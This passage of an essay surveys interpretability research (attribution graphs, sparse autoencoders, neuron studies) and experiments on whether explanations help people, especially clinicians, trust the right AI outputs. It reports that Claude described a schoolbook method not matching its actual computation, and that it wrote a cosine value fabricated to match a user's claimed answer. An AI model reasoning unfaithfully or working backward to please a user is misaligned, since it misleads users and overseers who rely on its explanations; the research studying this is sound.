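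The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A layer with 4,000 neurons might have 100,000 features, of which 50 are active on a given token. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and then name the feature, for example "Texas".

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the model with a sparse network trained to reproduce those parts' outputs. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and removed weak connections until the graph was small enough to study.

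When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". The replacement network is a surrogate, so it might have matched Claude's output through a different computation. To check, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and inserted those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence as removing a ruler from a photograph, except that the researchers changed an intermediate step of the computation rather than the input.

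The researchers used the most careful inspection then available, and they report that it gave them satisfying insight into how the model reached its answer for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even a short prompt could take a person hours to understand.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In one of the successes, Claude correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95, and the graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated the total at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the total ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

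When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. That method correctly adds 36 and 59, but it isn't the one the graph showed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them. If so, the mismatch doesn't require an intention to deceive, and it could be just as common in a model carefully trained to be honest.

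Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought can help because the model writes it first. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before it answers, it can use those tokens in later steps, and may then actually use the school method.

The same work shows that reasoning written before the answer isn't guaranteed to reflect the model's computation either. In one prompt, Claude had to multiply a cosine it couldn't calculate, and the user claimed to have got a final answer of 4. Claude wrote down a value for the cosine that would make the answer 4, and the graph traced that value back to the user's claim. On an easier problem, with a square root in place of the cosine, the graph showed that Claude did calculate the value it wrote down. A reader would have found the two texts much alike, and could have told them apart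 only by doing the calculation herself or inspecting the model's internals.

### Checking the inspectors

Researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and found that some heat maps had little to do with what the network had learned. Others have applied the same test to sparse autoencoders by training them on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, but the autoencoders still found features that people could name, and the standard summary scores often failed to distinguish these features from those found in trained models.

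One possible reason is that the structure was already in the text. A random network turns the word "Texas" into much the same pattern of activations every time, so an autoencoder can find the pattern, and a researcher will label it "Texas". The label is accurate, but it describes the input rather than anything the network learned to do with it. The result doesn't discredit the method, because some features of trained models clearly did come from learned computation. But a long list of sensibly named features is weak evidence that anyone understands a model. The Dallas experiment is much stronger evidence, because changing the Texas features changed the answer in the predicted way.

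A more recent method produces sentences instead of lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. The descriptions sometimes included things the model had not written, such as that it was being tested.

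This seems to be what Durán and Jongsma warned about, since the program that explains the black box is another language model with billions of weights. Its training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. In principle, the two copies could settle on phrases that help rebuild activations but mislead people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other interpretability techniques and by changing the prompts. As with other explanation methods, such checks stop the regress, but they support only the descriptions that someone has checked, and the method can produce far more descriptions than anyone will check.

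### Reading single neurons

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that neurons are mostly readable after all, which would make sparse autoencoders less necessary. In a 2023 study of a very small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand another 2–4%.

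Cammarata thinks that researchers mistook neurons' growth during training for disorder. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find its responses arbitrary. He also warns that the 90% depends on how one counts weak activations and what one treats as a single job, and he calls his essay a working hypothesis.

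The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tests the idea on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate the neurons. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison because a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from a random one. The descriptions also did well in a harder test. The researchers switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

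*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in an open Llama model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron made the token "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

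This is good evidence that the parts of a language model are more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. How much this helps people understand the whole model depends on how many parts there are. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If a model has 40 layers and writes a 200-token answer, that leaves 320 × 40 × 200, or about 2.6 million, neuron activations that matter to the answer. Reading them all at one per second would take a person about a month, which is far less than the 150 years for one photograph but still too long for a doctor.

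Larger models' computations are harder to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The difficulty for a person trying to follow the computation depends on that number rather than the share.

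### How hard is it to find a circuit?

People don't need to examine every neuron if they can find the few that matter for a particular behaviour, a group researchers call a circuit. For a single input, a circuit is sufficient if the output stays the same when researchers switch off everything outside it. Checking this takes one run of the model, but finding the smallest sufficient circuit is much harder. Even 300 neurons can form 2³⁰⁰ different circuits, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

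Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The problem is even harder if the circuit must work on every input, and it often remains hard if an approximately smallest circuit is enough.

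A weaker goal, finding a sufficient circuit with at least one indispensable neuron, is easy to reach. Suppose the neurons are switched off one after another, in any order, and the output is right with none of them off and wrong with all of them off. At some point, switching off one more neuron must change the output from right to wrong. By repeatedly halving the range, a computer can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 runs. The neurons still on just before that point form a sufficient circuit, and the next one to be switched off is indispensable to it. But the circuit may also contain many thousands of neurons that do nothing useful, so it may be no easier to read than the network.

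The theorems concern the worst case, and the networks people actually train may be much easier, just as planners find excellent delivery routes although the general routing problem is NP-hard. The results on neurons give some reason for hope, since sparse activity leaves fewer candidates to search. Researchers can also still find a useful circuit by luck or experience and then check it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Dallas. But the theorems rule out a general method that is both quick and certain to find the smallest circuit, so a researcher who has found a small one usually can't be sure that no smaller or quite different circuit would also work.

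However, computational complexity is probably not the main obstacle to removing opacity altogether. Even if someone found the smallest circuit for a diagnosis, it might have a million parts, and the process would remain opaque to anyone who could not survey them. An AI agent could survey them and write a summary, but readers would then need a reason to believe the summary.

### Less opaque to whom?

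Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person and a time, and progress since 2023 has been very uneven between people. It has been greatest for researchers who work for the developers, who can read a model's activations and intervene on them. Anthropic's researchers have also found concepts that a model is close to putting into words but doesn't write down (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). These researchers can now see some of the steps that lead to some outputs.

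Outsiders can do similar work on open models such as Qwen and Llama. It is uncertain whether their findings hold for the leading commercial models, because the designs of those models are not public, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Reading neurons is also not always the best way to get a practical result. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though the neurons needed no such training.

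A doctor who uses a commercial product has none of this access. She may see a chain of thought, which may contain mistakes about the ear that she can recognise. It may also leave out the remark by the referring doctor that decided the answer, and she cannot tell from the text whether it has. She learns what the developer's researchers have found about the model's internal computation only if the company publishes it, and then she has to trust their account.

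## Do explanations lead people to trust the right outputs?

A doctor may act on a heat map or a paragraph of reasoning whether or not it accurately describes how the model works. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how explanations affect people, and the results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. A person can say she trusts a program more, or follow its advice more often, without making better decisions.

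### Stated trust, acceptance and accuracy

*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 publications, reports that researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and seldom use standard questionnaires. They measure reliance by whether people take the advice, and performance by accuracy or speed. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) studied all three together in ten sonographers who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. It also introduced a measure of appropriate reliance, which means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

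A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate u₁, sees the program's estimate m, and then gives a final estimate u₂. The weight is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

If a doctor first puts the chance of melanoma at 40%, the program estimates 80% and she settles on 60%, the weight she gave the program's estimate is 20/40, or 0.5. It would be 0.5 whether or not the lesion turned out to be melanoma, so we can't tell from the weight alone whether she was right to change her mind.

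*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) shows that stated trust can rise without becoming more discriminating. Clinicians rated their trust in a classifier's diagnoses, first without explanations and later with them. Ratings were 17.5% higher on average with explanations, though some of the rise may have come from familiarity, since the explanations came second. In the later phase, clinicians could also see how confident the classifier was, yet their mean trust score was 6.95 when it was confident and 6.96 when it was not. Classifiers are usually wrong more often when their confidence is low, so trust should have been lower for those diagnoses if it tracked reliability.

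The clinicians' scores did depend on whether they agreed with the diagnosis. Across both phases, the mean was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. A doctor who trusts a program mainly when it agrees with her will seldom let it correct her mistakes.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explains an AI system's advice in conversation. People who said they trusted the system more were more likely to switch from a wrong initial answer when the AI was right, but less likely to keep a right initial answer when the AI was wrong. Their trust had no significant correlation with their accuracy.

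### What the pooled studies show

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which means that explainability goes with only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). Sampling error could explain only about 22% of the variation in results between studies. Judging by the spread they report, the true correlation probably lies between 0 and 0.4 in most settings.

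A correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since people who like a program may well rate it highly on everything. Atf and Lewis also write that they excluded qualitative studies, yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies as using methods such as interviews and observation. They call the correlation moderate in their summary and weak in their analysis, and "weak" seems more accurate.

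Studies of clinicians show similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed such studies and found that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Seven had mixed results, and in one, trust fell because the explanations highlighted the wrong places, as one would hope. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) also reviewed such studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. According to *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, they found that clear and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust, while confusing ones can leave it unchanged or lower it.

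It is harder to establish whether explanations improve decisions. In the imaging review, diagnosis improved in 23 of 34 studies, including one where accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. But many of these studies compared doctors before and after they received help. In that example, the help seems to have included both a program's diagnosis and its explanation, so the doctors might have done as well with the diagnosis alone.

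Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies and separated the effect of explanations from the effect of predictions. Haag reported both as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People who received an AI system's predictions with explanations did much better than people without help (g = 0.52, from about 4,600 participants). They did only slightly better than people who received the predictions without explanations (g = 0.09, from about 7,700 participants), so nearly all the benefit came from the predictions.

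An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is small. If people's accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, the explanations would raise their accuracy by about half a point, or one more correct decision in every 200.

Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based partly on how the experimenters had assigned people to groups. Explanations appeared to help most in the high-risk studies (g = 0.28) and hardly at all in the low-risk ones (g = 0.05, compatible with no effect). When he left out the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Lists of influential features, similar past cases and explanations of what would have to change to get a different output did not differ significantly in their effects.

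*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed a larger set of 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Neither result differed significantly between systems that provided explanations and those that didn't. Results varied widely between experiments, so some explanations could easily help and others do harm even if the average effect is near zero.

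The pooled studies also have weaknesses. Haag considered only classification tasks and accuracy, although an explanation might also save time or teach the user something. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, so it missed almost all the work on current language models. Many of the underlying studies are poor. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heat maps, found that only 53% of them reported any statistical analysis of how well people did.

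### Seeing the whole model

Single experiments show more clearly what goes wrong. The most instructive older one used a model simple enough to show in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a formula. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, but only some could see the formula, which used either two features or eight. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

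In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. On ordinary flats, they rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had a hidden formula with eight features. But their own estimates were no closer to their formula's predictions than the other group's were. Following the formula more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were.

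The researchers invented the last flat, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula counted all three bathrooms at the full rate and produced far too high a price. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, although the cause was on their screen. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

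Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible formula made people worse at correcting the model's prices because the numbers in it distracted them from the flat itself. Two more experiments suggest this explanation. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price on their own before seeing the model, and the visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting its prices. In the fourth, the researchers showed some of the 800 participants a message pointing out the flat's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The visible formula again made people worse at correcting the price when they didn't see the message, but the difference essentially disappeared when they did.

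The participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee and had no money at stake, and an estate agent would presumably have noticed the bathrooms. Still, seeing the formula made people worse at recognizing that the output was wrong, even though they understood how it arose. The usual excuse for failed explanations doesn't apply here, because the formula was the model, which made it a perfectly faithful explanation, and people could follow every step.

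### Persuasive explanations

By 2020, many researchers believed that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the studies behind this belief, the AI system was nearly always more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the system, while the system alone spotted them 87% of the time. When the system is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their results, even if they understand nothing, but using its answers directly would improve them further.

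Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. All the assisted groups saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

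On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. When people saw the system's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time. Adding highlighted words that supported the system's answer gave 88%, which is not a significant difference. In the other tasks, the system's advice also helped, and explanations added no measurable benefit.

The explanations did affect people's answers. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The invented table of appropriate reliance earlier showed much the same pattern, with explanations raising acceptance of both right and wrong outputs. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written a plausible argument for every option, so people saw a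 plausible argument even when the system recommended a wrong answer.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the system was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. The system made most of these mistakes on reviews that nearly everyone could classify without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the obvious mistakes and began to rely on the system less.

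The researchers also tried showing reasons for the second-best answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, as intended, but they did not become significantly more accurate. Doubting the system helped only if they also found the right answer themselves.

An explanation may not need content to be persuasive. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals with a real explanation, no explanation, or an empty one that gave no information about how the app had chosen. People trusted the app about as much with the empty explanations as with the real ones. With just 30 people split into three groups, this result is only suggestive, but it fits what Bansal and colleagues found with a much larger sample.

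The most worrying clinical evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with heat-map explanations.

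Each clinician also saw cases with advice from a deliberately biased model, for example one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. That advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with heat maps. The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis, which gave the clinicians the evidence they needed to reject the advice, but they mostly didn't use it.

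Explanations can help people find a model's faults without protecting its users from them. For example, a heat map that highlights a ruler beside a lesion could alert a researcher looking for faults, but a busy doctor who glances at the same map may not ask why the ruler is highlighted.

### Explanations that helped

Heat maps have worked better in other experiments. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two experiments in which people saw either a program's verdict alone or the same verdict with a heat map. In one, factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and in the other, radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on cases with and without a defect or lesion) by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. The radiologists'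 gain remained after the researchers controlled for experience, computer skills and speed.

These effects are large compared with Haag's average, and the participants were professionals doing their usual kind of work, so the small average is not reason enough to dismiss the results as flukes. Both this task and Jabbour's used chest X-rays, but the explanations were easier to check in this one. A radiologist shown a highlighted spot in the upper left lung can look there for a lesion, whereas a hospital doctor shown a map spread over both lungs still has to work out whether the cause is infection or a failing heart.

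Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how hard it was to check the AI's advice. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was easy, people accepted wrong advice equally often with and without explanations, as in most earlier work. When the maze was harder, they accepted wrong advice less often with explanations.

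The easier an explanation was to follow, the more it reduced acceptance of wrong advice. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. In the last study, the researchers measured the financial value people placed on explanations, which was higher when the maze was hard and the explanation was simple.

Experiments with language models fit this pattern. In 2025, Kim and colleagues asked 308 people to answer factual questions with the help of a language model's responses. When a response included supporting details, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong responses if the response came with sources, or if its supporting details contradicted one another. Readers can check a response against its sources, and they can see from a contradiction that something is wrong without looking anything up.

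In an earlier experiment, Si and colleagues compared how well a language model's explanations and search results helped 80 people check factual claims. People who read the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they were often misled when the explanation was wrong. They were misled less often when shown arguments both for and against the claim, but this still didn't help them more than search results did.

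Expressions of doubt can help too. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, published in 2024, 404 people answered medical questions. When the system began its answer with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and were right more often. The melanoma classifier's low confidence had no such effect on clinicians' stated trust. Perhaps a sentence is harder to ignore than a number, but this is a guess because the two experiments differ in so many ways.

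### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by proposing that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. A person who receives advice can accept it, check it, or do the task herself. Vasconcelos and colleagues think unthinking acceptance is closer to a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one, than to the mental laziness or misplaced trust that earlier researchers had often blamed. On this account, an explanation reduces people's acceptance of wrong outputs if it makes checking much easier.

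A simplified version of this idea fits on one line. Checking is worthwhile if

c < p × d × L

where c is the cost of the check, p is how often the person thinks the system is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch a mistake, and L is the cost of accepting a wrong output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting a wrong output wastes ten minutes of work, a check catches three mistakes in four, and the person believes the system is wrong one time in five. A check then saves her 0.2 × 0.75 × 600 = 90 seconds on average.

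| | Cost of checking | Believed error rate | Average saving | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 120 seconds | 20% | 90 seconds | No |
| Explanation that makes checking quick | 30 seconds | 20% | 90 seconds | Yes |
| The same explanation, if it also reassures her | 30 seconds | 4% | 18 seconds | No |

The last row shows how explanations can fail even if they make checking easier. A fluent explanation may convince users that the system is rarely wrong, so even a quick check seems pointless. *Beyond the Black Box* presents a more detailed mathematical model that also includes how explanations change people's beliefs about the system's quality. In that model too, the effect of an explanation can depend on how much it explains.

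This account fits most of the experiments. The highlighted words in a beer review saved little effort, because reading the whole review took only about 17 seconds. An argument for one answer to a logic question takes about as much thought to assess as the question takes to answer. The price formula made it easy to check the model's arithmetic, which nobody doubted, but people needed to check whether the price was sensible, and that required looking at the flat. By contrast, a heat map over a small lesion shows a radiologist exactly where to look.

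It also fits a result from Vaccaro and colleagues that isn't about explanations. When people were better at a task than the AI system, the two together usually did better than either alone. When the system was better, the two together usually did worse than the system alone, though still better than the people alone. In one set of experiments they describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. Someone who knows birds can easily see that the system has made a mistake, but hardly anyone can tell a good fake review from a real one, even with help.

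The evidence for this account is still limited. Vasconcelos and colleagues directly varied how hard it was to check an answer, but they used mazes, where anyone can be certain of the answer by tracing the path. Few diagnoses can be checked with that certainty. For the other experiments, the difficulty of checking is a later interpretation, and one could too readily assume that checking was easy wherever explanations worked. Haag's preferred theory, that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, could explain many of the same results.

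If the account is right, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A line drawn through a maze helps a person confirm the exit even if the program found it another way. A radiologist who looks where the heat map points and sees a lesion has checked the diagnosis against the X-ray, even if the network didn't use that spot. She has learned that this output is right, though the network is as opaque to her as before.

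Conversely, a perfectly faithful explanation may not make an output any quicker to check. A doctor told that the skin network had responded to the lesion's border would still have to judge the border herself, which would take about as long as examining the lesion without the explanation.

### Automation complacency

In their 2021 commentary, Véliz and colleagues noted that automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a decision support system is, would be particularly dangerous in medicine. They added that a philosophical argument that black boxes are trustworthy does not show whether they make doctors more or less complacent. They wondered whether transparency might offer some protection, because a clinician who can retrace a recommendation can be held more accountable for her decision.

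*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. Other clinicians trusted the systems too little. They dismissed alerts or lost faith in a system after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was performing as well as expected.

On the evidence so far, transparency alone does little to stop people from trusting wrong outputs. People who could see the whole price formula were less likely to correct its worst mistake. In Bansal's study, explanations of the system's answer made participants more likely to accept wrong answers on two of three tasks. Jabbour's clinicians followed biased advice almost as often with a heat map showing that something was wrong as without one. The exceptions are explanations that let people check the output quickly, because checking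 helps them catch mistakes.

Accountability may do more than explanations to keep people from trusting wrong outputs. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money, and a doctor who has to answer for her decisions also has more to lose from a mistake. This supports part of Véliz and colleagues' suggestion, but the protection comes from responsibility, not from seeing inside the algorithm. A hospital could hold a doctor responsible for checking a black box's diagnosis against the lesion, as it already does with a colleague's diagnosis. If she has no practical way to check, making her more accountable will probably lead her to ignore the program even when it is right.

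Forcing people to think has a similar drawback. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment that used methods such as making people wait before they saw the explanation. People accepted fewer wrong outputs, but also fewer right ones. They did best with the versions of the system that they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how much trust they produce. Asking people for their own estimate first seems to be a gentler method, judging by the third experiment on flats.

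People might also learn from experience when to believe a system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and were never told which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 publications included conditions with that feedback.

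People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people had explanations but no feedback (g = −0.31), and tended to do better when people had both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30). The difference is large, but only 24 effect sizes come from conditions with both, and the plausible range for them runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the set varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies may be responsible. The negative figure compares people and AI together with the better of the two alone, not with people who had the same advice without explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations did harm.

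Bansal's experiment suggests some caution here. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, and they and the system did better together than either did alone. But they did equally well without explanations. Feedback may therefore help mainly by teaching people when the system fails, with or without explanations.

A doctor using the skin network would get this kind of feedback on only some of her decisions. If she accepts a verdict of melanoma, a biopsy will soon show whether it was right. If she accepts a verdict of "harmless", the patient goes home without a biopsy, and the doctor may never hear about a melanoma that another clinic finds a year later. She would learn a lot about the network's false alarms but very little about the cancers it misses, unless the clinic followed up some of the patients it sent home.

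## Can reliability be justified without looking inside?

A clinic that followed up the patients it sent home could find out how often the skin network misses a melanoma, even if it didn't know how the network works. Durán and Jongsma want belief in black boxes to rest on this kind of evidence. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts a general theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1979.

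### Goldman's espresso machine

According to Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A child who counts four apples is justified in believing there are four, because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer. She doesn't have to know why counting works. A child who guesses "four" isn't justified, even if she is right. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a good machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a bad machine may have made one good cup by luck.

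The word "tends" can refer to how often a process has been right so far, or to how often it would be right over a suitable range of cases, whether or not they ever come up. Durán prefers the second reading. It suits new programs better, since a classifier that has not yet been used on patients has no record but may still tend to be right. It also explains what was wrong with the classifier that had learned to recognise rulers, which had a good record on the photographs people had tried but would have failed on most others.

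### From simulations to medical AI

Durán and Formanek applied the theory to computer simulations in 2018. They define a person's belief about a simulation's results as justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. The belief may be narrow (the Arctic will warm as theory predicts) or broad (the results are accurate enough for their intended use).

Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman on one point. They require the believer to show that the process is reliable, because otherwise their theory could not account for the effort scientists put into testing their programs. A researcher who relies on a check must also be able to give reasons for thinking that the check is reliable. For example, one well-known simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from a random arrangement of households. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good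 the rest of the program is.

This requirement makes the theory more useful to someone who is deciding what to believe. Under Goldman's version, a doctor's belief is justified if her program is in fact reliable, but that doesn't help her find out whether it is. But the requirement also means that each reason needs a further reason, and Durán and Formanek admit in a footnote that they cannot say where their chain of reliable processes ends.

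Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, which later papers call reliability indicators. The first, verification and validation, combines two checks. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with real-world measurements. A simulation of an epidemic could pass verification but fail validation if its equations misrepresented how people meet.

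In robustness analysis, researchers check whether quite different models give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe how Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into connected regions and assumed that people mixed evenly within them. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of the population infected was 5 to 10% larger in the regional model. Ajelli and colleagues attributed this difference to the assumption of even mixing. The predicted timing was therefore more robust than the predicted size of the epidemic.

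A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations also counts as evidence, because engineers keep techniques that work and drop those that fail. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses in the 1980s. Its makers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, its operators lacked the training to respond to them, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent an overdose.

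The last indicator is expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions behind a simulation and know roughly what results to expect. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, since experts can be idiosyncratic. They rank verification and validation higher because these are based on mathematics. In climate science, however, expertise matters more because validation data are scarce.

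Durán and Jongsma applied the theory to medicine with an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They argue that staff are justified in believing a dose is right because the program is reliable and therefore right most of the time. They mention that some of the indicators need adjusting for AI but don't say how.

Validation matters much more for a neural network than for a simulation, because verification and robustness analysis are both weaker. People who write a simulation start from equations and can verify the program against them. Engineers can verify that a network's training software works as intended, but they have no correct rule for identifying melanoma to compare with the rule the network learns. The two flu simulations made different assumptions, so their agreement was some evidence for the result, while ten networks trained on the same photographs might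 all have learned to look for the ruler.

### Three types of indicator

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán sorts the indicators into three types. Technical performance includes validation, robustness, the history of implementations, and how people collected the data and chose the program's design. Scientific practice includes expert knowledge and how far the program incorporates accepted theories and concepts. He calls the third type, which is new, the social construction of reliability. Other people scrutinize the program and its outputs by debating the results, trying to replicate them and comparing them with what their field already accepts. Durán holds that the first two types are both necessary but not sufficient, even together.

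He also changes the definition so that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, which requires people to have built and maintained it according to a range of indicators.

The "only if" in Durán's definition is too strong. Suppose a program that chooses its answers at random returns "melanoma" for the ear, and the dermatologist then looks at the ear and recognises a melanoma herself. She is surely justified in believing the output, even though the program is unreliable. Durán presumably means justification that comes from the program alone, and the definition is reasonable on that reading. But it leaves open whether the indicators are evidence that a system is reliable or part of what makes it reliable, and his two main examples support different answers.

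### Baricitinib

In early 2020, Richardson and colleagues used BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help people with COVID-19. The system combines research papers with biomedical and drug-industry data in a knowledge graph, a network of links between diseases, genes and drugs. It proposed baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The graph linked baricitinib to proteins that affect how viruses enter and infect cells, and to JAK1 and JAK2, two proteins that carry inflammatory signals. Some other candidate drugs acted on only one of these targets, and the graph gave reasons to think they would be less effective or, in some cases, unsafe.

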